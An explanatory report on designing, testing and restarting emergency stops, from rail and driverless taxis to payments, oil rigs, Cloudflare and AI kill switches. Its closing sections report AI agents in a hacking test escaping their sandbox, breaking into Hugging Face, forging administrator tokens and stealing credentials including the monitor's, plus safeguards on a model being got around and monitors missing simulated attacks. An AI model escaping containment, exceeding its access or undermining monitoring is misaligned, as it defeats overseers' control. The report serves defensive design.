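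By October 2015, the rail regulator had listed all six of the investigators' recommendations as implemented (Eyles, 2015). But in May 2023, smoke entered a train as it was leaving Clapham Common. The train stopped with two cars in the tunnel and four at the platform, and about 100 of its 500 passengers got themselves out (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common*, 2024). Railway Gazette quoted the investigators as saying that the Holland Park incident had been used in staff training for some years and then dropped.

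### A safe stop for one car can block a city

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state its "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that a car does not qualify as having handled the problem by itself if it simply pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not.

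On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but an unsure car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. This had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator this timeline:

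| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals failed, and the cars coped |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended the service and sped up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, incorrectly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

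These figures do not include how long cars blocked the road, which Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors in March 2026. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's first-responder line, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

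Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car, but here hundreds of cars depended on the same group of remote workers. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. Cars rarely wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are standing at junctions, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Smith adds that stalled cars blocked each other, so remote workers may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

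A fleet therefore needs its own safe state. For the taxis, this could mean parking out of traffic, with a limit on how many cars may wait in one area and enough staff to collect those that cannot move. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. With the second change, Waymo probably accepts a little more risk at each junction to keep the streets clear. Neither change would get answers to the cars if the power cut also took down the mobile network, a possibility Smith raises.

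### A payment interrupted halfway

Programs also need to stop in an orderly way. One way is "draining", in which the copies of the refund program take no new work but finish their current refunds. But if those refunds are wrong, draining completes more wrong payments, so the program should cancel them where it can.

A job that runs for six hours takes too long to drain. Instead, it can save its progress at checkpoints and resume from the last one. If saving takes *C* seconds, the job saves every *T* seconds, and stops happen every *M* seconds on average, the fraction of time lost is about

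*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after a stop. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). If saving takes ten seconds and the job stops once a day, the best interval is about 22 minutes.

Payments need more care, because repeating one can pay somebody twice. Suppose the program is issuing refund 8123, for $50. It takes the money from the shop's account at one bank, records the debit in its journal, then pays the money into the customer's account at another bank. If the program stops between the debit and the credit, the shop has lost $50 and the customer has not received it.

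If both accounts were in one database, the database could treat the two changes as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. After a restart, it would find the unfinished transaction and undo the debit. With two banks, the program itself has to repair the payment. It can pay the customer, or take a compensating action, which here means returning the $50 to the shop.

However, the journal may not show exactly where the program stopped.

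| When the program stopped | What the journal shows | Who has the $50 | If the program pays again | If it returns the money to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the credit | Debit made | Neither account | The refund is complete | The refund is cancelled |
| After the credit, before the bank's reply arrived | Debit made | The customer | The customer gets $100 | The shop and the customer both have $50 |

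The journal is the same in both cases, but the right repair is different. The solution is to make each step safe to repeat, which programmers call "idempotent". The program attaches the number 8123 to every request, and each bank keeps a list of the numbers it has processed. If 8123 arrives again, the bank repeats its earlier answer without moving the money again, so the restarted program can repeat both steps. The banks must keep their lists for longer than any stop might last, since a list that covers only 24 hours would not prevent a double payment after a weekend's outage.

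This protects against repeated requests but not against the faulty update. If the update gives each duplicate refund a new number, the banks will treat each duplicate as a new payment. After stopping for that fault, the shop should finish only the refunds that it can match to returned goods, and reverse the others.

Some actions have no good compensation. A customer may already have spent the money, and nobody can unsend an e-mail. A designer can reduce the damage by putting the steps that are hardest to reverse last.

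### Handing over to a simpler controller

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its safe state has to be another way of flying. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for systems like this. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, and a simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, is ready to take over. A monitor tracks the system's condition and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

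Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle. Its simple controller can only brake, slowing the shuttle by 5 metres a second every second. From speed *v*, with deceleration *b*, the shuttle needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, which is 40 metres here. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away, it may act too late, because it checks only every half second. Before the next check, the complex controller could speed the shuttle up by 1 metre a second and cover 10.25 metres. Braking from 21 metres a second would then take 44.1 metres. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the distance falls below

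10.25 + 44.1 ≈ 54.4 metres

If the obstacle is farther away than that, the shuttle can still stop in time after the next check, whatever the complex controller does in between. This guarantee holds even if the complex controller is full of bugs and nobody understands it, but it depends on the monitor's sensors, the brakes and the assumed limit on acceleration.

Aviation engineers call this approach "runtime assurance", and ASTM International's standard F3269 describes it for aircraft with complex software. A related system on F-16 fighters takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up, and takes over when that path would pass too close to the terrain. Taking over earlier would leave more room for error but would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

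The shop could have a simple refund program that pays only one refund per order, up to $50, after the warehouse has scanned the returned item. Other refunds would wait for a person. The monitor would have to switch to this program while the shop still had enough money for its refunds. Suppose the simple program needs $60,000 to last the weekend, the complex one can pay out at most $5,000 a minute, and checking and switching take two minutes. The monitor should then switch when the balance falls to $70,000.

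The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the balance rose above $70,000, the two programs might keep alternating. Before switching back, the shop should require a much higher balance and, if a bug caused the switch, a fix for that bug.

### Restarting

Before restarting, the operator needs to know that the problem will not happen again. Perez describes how the US aviation regulator handled two grounded Boeing models. Neither grounding order set a return date. The regulator let the 737 MAX fly again only after specifying repairs that every aircraft needed before flying. In 2013 it let the 787 return once airlines had modified its battery system, without waiting for the accident investigation to end. An operator can therefore restart without a complete explanation of the problem if there is good evidence that a change has removed the danger.

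Restarting a system can destroy the evidence needed to find out what went wrong. After the Holland Park incident, London Underground did not set the train aside for investigation. When staff later uncoupled its cars, they erased a computer log, so investigators could not establish whether a brake had also been dragging. Restarting a program likewise erases its working memory. The shop can cut one faulty copy off from the network and the bank, save its memory and logs, and then end it. It should not delay stopping the other copies while it does this.

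Once the required people approve the restart, the shop can resume refunds in stages, as Anthropic did with its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026. Suppose the 40 copies can together pay 300 refunds a minute at full speed, or 7.5 each.

| Copies running | Time | Refunds paid | Faults with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 75 | Those that affect at least 1 refund in 25 |
| 4 | 100 minutes | 3,000 | Those that affect at least 1 refund in 1,000 |
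| 40 | From then on | 300 a minute | Rarer ones, given time |

Starting with one copy limits the damage if the original fault is still there, and the longer stage gives rarer problems time to appear. But restarting in stages also makes the backlog larger. If customers request 240 refunds a minute and the stop lasted two hours, 28,800 are waiting. At full speed, the shop can clear only 60 of them a minute while keeping up with new requests, so clearing the backlog would take eight hours. Restarting in stages adds about 23,000 more and raises the time to about 14 and a half hours. The shop might reasonably shorten the second stage if engineers have found the bug and tested the repair.

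Clients can make the surge worse by all reconnecting at once, as Google's restarting copies did in June 2025, so they need the same random, lengthening waits between retries. The shop should also admit only as many requests as it can handle and queue the rest. It can tell customers that their refunds are queued, so that they do not submit them again.

### Who pays when an essential service stops?

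A stop often burdens other people as well as the operator. The Torrance refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year after its explosion, which raised gasoline prices and cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery in Torrance* (2017). In San Francisco, Waymo's stalled cars burdened other road users and people waiting for emergency crews. City officials told Waymo that removing its vehicles was not their responsibility. Smith argues that first responders in such cities are effectively subsidising driverless cars.

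Public authorities can impose similar costs when they order a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An operator who does not pay these costs has less reason to prepare a good fallback. A regulator or a customer's contract can require one, or make the operator pay for retrieving vehicles and supplying a substitute service. But money cannot always replace the service. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would leave the plants down, and their output would take days to recover. The country would need to have stored water and staff able to run the plants without the agent before anyone had to stop it.

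## How do operators know the stop works before they need it?

A stop mechanism is hard to check because it sits idle nearly all the time. For example, a shutdown valve on a pipeline may stand open for years. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, point out that automatic diagnostics reveal almost no faults in a valve while it is open. If the valve has stuck, nobody will know until an emergency or a test requires it to close.

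A stop can become unreliable even if its own code stays the same, because the programs around it keep changing. If the shop adds a second refund program for gift cards in the spring, a kill switch that worked in January may leave that program running in June.

### Proof tests and their coverage

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. The basic formulas for the probability of failure on demand assume a perfect test, which would have to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every dangerous fault and introduce no new ones.

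HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why real tests fall short. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Technicians cannot test other parts while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to toxic or flammable materials. Some test methods also miss faults in duplicated channels.

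The coverage of a test, *c*, is the share of hidden dangerous faults that it reveals. If tests take place every *T* hours and the remaining faults wait for a full overhaul every *T*<sub>o</sub> hours, then for a single channel

probability of failure on demand ≈ *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*<sub>o</sub>/2

Rausand and Lundteigen describe a channel that develops one hidden fault per million hours, with yearly tests that catch 80% of faults and an overhaul every ten years. The calculated failure rate is about 12 in 1,000 demands, compared with 4.4 if the tests were perfect. Faults that the tests miss cause more than two-thirds of those 12 failures.

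A partial test checks only some of the ways a part can fail, so that the plant can keep running. Technicians might close a valve 15% of the way, far enough to show that it is not stuck but not far enough to disturb the flow. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses illustrative failure rates to apply this to a valve in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years.

| How the valve can fail | Failures a year | Does the partial test reveal it? |
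|---|---|---|
| The device that releases its air pressure fails | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve leaks or does not close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

Without partial tests, the valve fails on 32 in 1,000 demands. With a partial test every three months, it fails on 15. Even hourly partial tests would only reduce this to 14, because the remaining failures come from faults that partial tests cannot detect.

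Some plants use partial tests to save money by running the full test less often. In HSE's example, the plant could wait almost nine years between full tests and be no safer than before.

A test may also measure too little. According to Chemical Processing, the least effective test of automated valves, which is probably also the most common, records only whether the valve moved. A valve can move but close too slowly to prevent an accident, so Valve Magazine (2017) warns against leaving the response time unmeasured.

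### From the real trigger to the real effect

In the 61508 Association's pipeline example, the valves accounted for three-quarters of the chance of failure. A test of the sensors and the controller but not the valves would therefore miss most of the risk.

A test can also miss a fault by starting partway through the sequence it is meant to check. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. A drum there had an alarm that should have sounded when rising liquid lifted a float. Every six months, technicians tested the alarm by pushing the float up with a metal rod, instead of raising the liquid as the manufacturer had recommended. This hid a defect in the float, and the alarm stayed silent on the day of the accident.

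The shop can make both mistakes with its kill switch. The test should start with a faulty refund that the monitoring program has to detect, and continue until payments stop at the bank.

| Where the test ends | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The control plane stores "refunds off" | An engineer can log in and give the order | Copies that never receive the order |
| All 40 copies acknowledge the order | The order arrived | A copy that acknowledges it and keeps paying |
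| The bank receives no more refunds | Payments have stopped | A copy that had nothing to pay during the test |

As a final check, the shop can ask each copy to refund one penny to the shop's own account during the test and confirm that no money arrives.

The shop can run most tests without suspending all refunds by stopping one copy each night, which covers all 40 in under six weeks. This does not show that a single order reaches every copy at once, so the shop also needs to stop all the copies together occasionally, at a quiet hour.

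Unplanned stops also provide evidence of whether the mechanism works. HSE's *Control systems* advises that a protection system should indicate when something has called for a safety action and whether the action took place. Operators can use that record to treat even a false stop as a test.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed, should have sealed the well. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and close off the hole.

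The blades could close without an order from the rig. The preventer had two control units, the yellow pod and the blue pod, with two computers in each. Once the crew had armed the automatic emergency function, or "deadman", the computers checked for the loss of three things: electricity and communication from the rig, contact between the pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. If all three were lost, the four computers would try to close the blades using batteries and pressurised fluid stored on the seabed, and any one of the computers should have been able to do this alone.

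The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires made it appear that the rig's power and communications had failed. The board believes the pod therefore kept monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, which drained its 27-volt battery before the accident. Without that battery, the pod could not operate its valves.

In the yellow pod, the valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the blades had two coils, either of which could open it. Somebody had wired them to oppose each other, so when both received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. But one of the pod's computers ran on a 9-volt battery that was probably too weak to work in the cold water, so only one coil received current and the valve opened.

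The board concludes that the blades most likely began to close that night, because one fault had cancelled another. Several minutes earlier, the crew had stopped the flow by closing another part of the preventer around the drill pipe. But the pipe had buckled to one side, so the blades punctured it without cutting all the way through, and the well began to flow again. Earlier investigations, most of which lacked the later test results, reached other conclusions about whether the emergency function worked.

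The crew tested the blowout preventer every week, but only the parts needed for daily drilling. A test could close the blades at low pressure through one valve, while the deadman used high pressure through another. No US rule required a test of the high-pressure function or of the deadman. Three weeks after the accident, BP (2010) wrote that crews tested emergency systems at the surface but did not typically test them once the preventer was on the seabed.

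Surface tests could have revealed the faults only if technicians had tested each channel separately. Suppose each of four computers has an independent 10% chance of a hidden fault. A test of the whole system would pass 9,999 times in 10,000 because it needs only one working computer, even though at least one computer would be faulty in about a third of cases.

Cameron, the manufacturer, tested each computer by itself at the factory, and cut the power and the hydraulic pressure in both orders. The board found that the faulty wiring could not have passed the factory tests, and that the valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig since then. The miswired valve would have passed a test of one coil at a time. Transocean, the rig's owner, had instructions for testing rebuilt valves with both coils switched on, but the board found no record of anyone doing this.

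Faulty test equipment later misled the investigators as well. The equipment switched on both coils when they tried to switch on one, and only one when they tried to switch on both. Their first results therefore seemed to show that the valve worked with both coils on.

US rules now require a deadman test at the surface and another on the seabed, where the operator must confirm with a five-minute pressure test that the blades have closed (eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*). These tests include the final element, the blades. But the board warned in 2014 that a preventer with the same hidden faults could still pass, because crews did not have to test the four computers separately. The rule's text still does not require separate tests, although it also requires operators to follow an industry standard, API Standard 53.

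Even a thorough test of a blowout preventer's controls doesn't show whether its blades can cut the drill pipe. Crews test the blades on an empty hole because cutting pipe can damage them. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used pipe too thick for the blades to cut reliably.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 shows how a stop can work many times and then fail on a case nobody has tried. The company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do this, engineers were gradually rolling out a change that let Cloudflare's software hold more of each request in memory for inspection. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and decided to turn it off because it did not affect customers' traffic.

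They used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. Staff had used it in several earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure this time too. But the rules have different actions, such as "block", "log" and "skip". The rule behind the testing tool had the action "execute", which runs another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of that kind. Cloudflare published this timeline the same day:

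| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The order went out through the global configuration system, which had no gradual stages |
| 08:48 | It had reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts sounded and staff declared an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reversed the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal had reached the whole network and traffic recovered |

Cloudflare's older traffic software skipped the rule as intended, but the next step failed because it needed the rule's results. This bug had gone unnoticed for many years. It affected customers who used both the older software and a standard set of Cloudflare's rules, and who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The newer software, written in a language that prevents this type of error, handled the same instruction correctly.

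The order and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so most of the 25 minutes passed between them. Cloudflare reports that staff identified the problem soon after the change. In its later repair plan, the company wrote that during both of its late-2025 outages, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems failed along with the services that depended on them.

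Cloudflare finished the repairs in 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them in stages. It monitors for errors and automatically reverses a change that causes them. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first.

Cloudflare also created backup authorisation routes for 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using the new routes. Cloudflare's account does not include how long they took or how many succeeded, so outsiders cannot tell how well the routes worked.

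### Fast stops and gradual changes

Snapstone can roll out in stages the kind of setting that caused the December outage. A staged rollout would have exposed the bug on a small share of traffic, but it would also slow an emergency stop, as it would at Google.

Staff can avoid much of this conflict if they use the fast route only in emergencies. Turning off the testing tool on 5 December wasn't urgent, so the engineers could have done it in stages. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant global changes are useful but "rarely necessary".

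The engineers can do the slow work before a real emergency by rehearsing every variant of the stop. Cloudflare named four typical rule actions and had two versions of its traffic software, which makes eight combinations. Automatically testing all eight before each release would have found the bug. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With five kinds of refund, four payment methods and three software versions, the shop would have 60.

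A very small stop mechanism needs fewer rehearsals. Cloudflare's switch removed one step from the middle of a process, and the next step could not work without the missing one. The bank's block on refunds does not depend on how the refund program works inside, so operators have far fewer combinations to test.

Engineers should also be able to reverse a stop quickly if it causes harm. A quick reversal limited Cloudflare's outage to 25 minutes. But at the shop, reversing a stop means restarting refunds, which several people must approve. If they take an hour to answer, a mistaken stop lasts an hour. The shop can accept that delay for refunds, but a hospital would need approvers on duty at all times.

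The last option is to stop one region or one copy first, then the others after a brief automatic check. If the shop waits 15 seconds between stopping its first copy and the other 39, the faulty program makes about 60 more wrong payments. That is acceptable because the check can catch a stop order that would break the payment records. The engineer should be able to skip the wait, and the order should go ahead if the check returns no result, because a broken check must not block a stop.

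Gergely argues in *The Pulse* that gradual releases slow down every change and make little sense for smaller companies. A small company may do better to rehearse its few stop orders thoroughly and leave most other settings alone.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to find out whether the safeguards work. Each fault below imitates a problem from the refund example or a real outage.

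| Fault to inject | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cut one copy's network connection | The copy stops when its lease expires |
| Freeze one copy for two minutes, then let it resume | The bank rejects its late refund |
| Make the login service refuse everyone | Engineers get in by the emergency route |
| Apply the stop while the servers are overloaded | The order still arrives within the limit |

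The engineers should begin with one copy and agree beforehand when to call off the test, because otherwise they may cause the outage they were trying to prevent.

Google has run exercises of this kind, called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), since 2006. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* explains that the programme's founders wanted to expose unknown risks in technical systems and business processes, and that an emergency is much easier to analyse when it is not real. According to *Weathering the Unexpected*, the programme grew into an annual, company-wide event lasting several days.

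Some exercises test people more than machines. Google's 2007 scenario was a zombie attack on a data centre. In *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013), Kripa Krishnan, who helped to run the programme, explains that zombies go after the staff, which turns a problem with machines into "more of a people problem". A company has the same problem if the only two engineers who know how to stop a program are unavailable.

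Drills matter because people are often the least reliable part of the stop. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly one time in ten when needed. Even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it accepts no failure rate below one in 100. Companies rarely publish measured results from their drills, so there is little evidence on how much drills lower these rates.

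### What a good drill measures

A drill should produce numbers that the operator can compare with the design and with the previous drill. The illustrative results below are for a large retailer with 10,000 workers, 60-second leases and a rule that three of five people must approve a restart.

| Measure | How to take it | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop time | From the order to the last refund in the bank's records | 4 minutes 10 seconds; the design limit was 66 seconds | A child process had a login token that outlasted its lease |
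| Share of copies reached | Workers that obeyed the pushed order, out of all that held permission to run | 9,988 of 10,000 | Twelve workers had lost contact and stopped only when their leases expired |
| Who was reachable | Approvers who answered within five minutes of an unannounced call | 2 of 5 | One had left the company and two had changed phones |
| Time to restart | From the decision to restart until the backlog was gone | 3 hours 50 minutes | The third approval took 50 minutes |

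The retailer would have learned little by checking only whether refunds stopped, because they did. It should repeat the drill after repairing the faults, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

A few successful drills do not show that a stop is reliable. If a company runs a drill every month and all 12 succeed in a year, it can say with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 22% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 uses would take about 300 successful tests, or 25 years of monthly drills. An automatic nightly test could reach 300 in ten months, but it would not test whether an engineer answers the phone.

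## Which of these methods carry over to AI systems?

The refund program was easy to define because it was 40 copies of the same code, all on servers the shop controlled. An AI agent is harder to stop because its parts usually belong to several companies.

Suppose the shop replaces the refund program with an agent that reads complaints and decides whom to refund. The agent consists of a language model, which runs on its provider's servers, and an ordinary program, which runs on the shop's. The program sends each complaint to the model, which replies with either a message for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as "refund order 512". The program passes any tool request to a tool gateway, which holds the bank credentials and allows or blocks each request. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step.

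### Where can an AI system be stopped?

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at every level from the chips to the software. The owner with technical control over a switch may not be the company that built or uses the AI. Most levels offer both narrow and broad stops. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

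The table below combines these levels with Perez's list of places where an agent can be halted and with the levels offered by Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Agent Kill Switch can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and block the credentials the agent needs. The last column applies each stop to the shop.

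| Place | Who controls it | What may continue | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The shop | The agent's other sessions | One customer waits |
| The agent's program | The shop or its cloud company | Refunds already requested, or a copy started elsewhere | All the agent's customers wait |
| Credentials | The shop and the bank | Anything that uses other credentials | Other programs with the same credential stop |
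| Tool gateway | The shop | Attempts by another route | Every agent behind the gateway loses its tools |
| Model service | The model's provider | The shop's program and instructions already given | Everyone using the model, unless the provider blocks only the shop |
| Network | Network operators and cloud companies | Work inside the disconnected part | Everything else on that connection |
| Chips and power | The data centre, or a licensing body if the chips need a licence | Effects on other systems | Everyone whose work runs on those machines |

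Cutting the power can also damage the logs that investigators need.

The right place to stop an AI system depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a provider can stop a person from misusing a hosted model by restricting that person's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad stops, controlled by different owners. Whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident comes from, which stop would do the least damage, how to reach its owner and how to check the result. The organization can write down most of this in advance.

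### Anthropic withdraws Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

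This timeline comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a test script that Willison (2026) ran about once a minute.

| Eastern time, 12 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | Officials telephoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a company source |
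| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the written directive |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 was still answering Willison's script |
| 9:59 p.m. | The script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8, a less capable model |

This user lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the written order. Axios also reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic and the government were still talking for part of that day, so the interval does not measure how fast the switch itself works.

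The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator can limit a stop to certain users only if it can identify them. But collecting the nationality of hundreds of millions of users would also create risks, so a company might reasonably accept a broader stop.

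Anthropic considered the stop unjustified. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the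 settlement a "fragile truce".

### OpenAI searches for the last copy

OpenAI's stop in July 2026 was harder because its staff did not at first know what they had to stop. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find material there that would help with their test tasks. OpenAI later published this sequence:

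| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to a test called ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
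| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test |
| 23 July | Staff reported that everything using the research model's family had shut down, and locked down the models' weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
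| 29 July | Staff found and shut down another version from the same family |

Detection worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the decision that followed was wrong. Network scanning can look normal during a hacking test. On 5 July, staff repaired the damaged service and soon resumed the tests. The incident response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with each other.

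The delay on 19 July also mattered because, in the five and a half hours between the alarm and the first stop, agents gained full control of a server and created an administrator account. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Agents with such credentials might be able to interfere with the next alarm.

About ten days passed between the first order to stop and the shutdown of the last known version. During that time, OpenAI widened the order from one test to a whole family of models. It did not link the last version to the break-in, but staff had reported the family shut down six days before they found that version. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by workload, agent or task, which should give staff a better inventory.

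Perez points out that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. It did not need an inventory of OpenAI's agents. Similarly, the bank in the shop example can block refunds without knowing how many copies are running.

OpenAI has since set its most severe alarms to page staff at any hour, and it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have brought the 19 July stop forward by about five hours. Its effect on 27 June is less certain, because staff had an explanation for the alarm and might have judged the alarm false. The rule still depends on people, but OpenAI is working on automatic termination for cases where nobody answers a page.

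OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. The earlier alarm shows that paging staff is not enough if they let the activity continue.

### Leases, gateways and locked weights

Expiring credentials work for agents much as leases do for ordinary programs, provided that the agent cannot issue credentials itself.

OpenAI's agents broke that condition. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens and forged an administrator's token. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in storage and forged another token. Revoking the tokens one by one would not have stopped the agents while they had the key, because they could forge more. The agents also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on an improvised message board. The shop's bank should therefore accept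 a credential only from the gateway meant to hold it, so that a stolen copy does not work elsewhere.

The gateway can serve as the independent stop channel because it runs outside the model. If fixed code in the gateway limits refunds to $50 and one per order, the model's requests cannot override those limits. Switching the gateway off stops all refunds through it, even if the agent keeps sending requests.

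The gateway should be small, however. OpenAI used Artifactory to give agents controlled access to software, but it was a large product with many functions, and agents found several previously unknown flaws in it. Many workloads also shared one credential, so staff could not cut off a single agent by revoking it. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network control, one around each agent's sandbox and one around the wider group of servers.

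Some gateways use a second AI model to judge requests. This can catch problems that fixed rules miss, but repeating the check with the same model adds less protection than it seems to, and adding a different kind of check would help more. Axios describes a test of the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 at least once but not every time, and 20 never, so it caught at least 23% of attempts overall. If each attempt had independently had a 23% chance of being caught, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten times, instead of 20.

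Two-person control suits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can reliably recall a copy once it has left the company. Two people should therefore have to approve copying, moving or loading the weights, while any engineer on duty should be able to stop the model alone. After the July incident, OpenAI moved its research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A company could split an encryption key between two people, as the shop did with its restart key. Splitting the key would not affect a model that is already running, because its weights are in the machine's memory.

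### Chips that need a licence to run

If somebody steals a model's weights and runs them on other machines, the developer's switches no longer work. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes AI chips that stop unless somebody keeps authorising them. The design is a dead-man control because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

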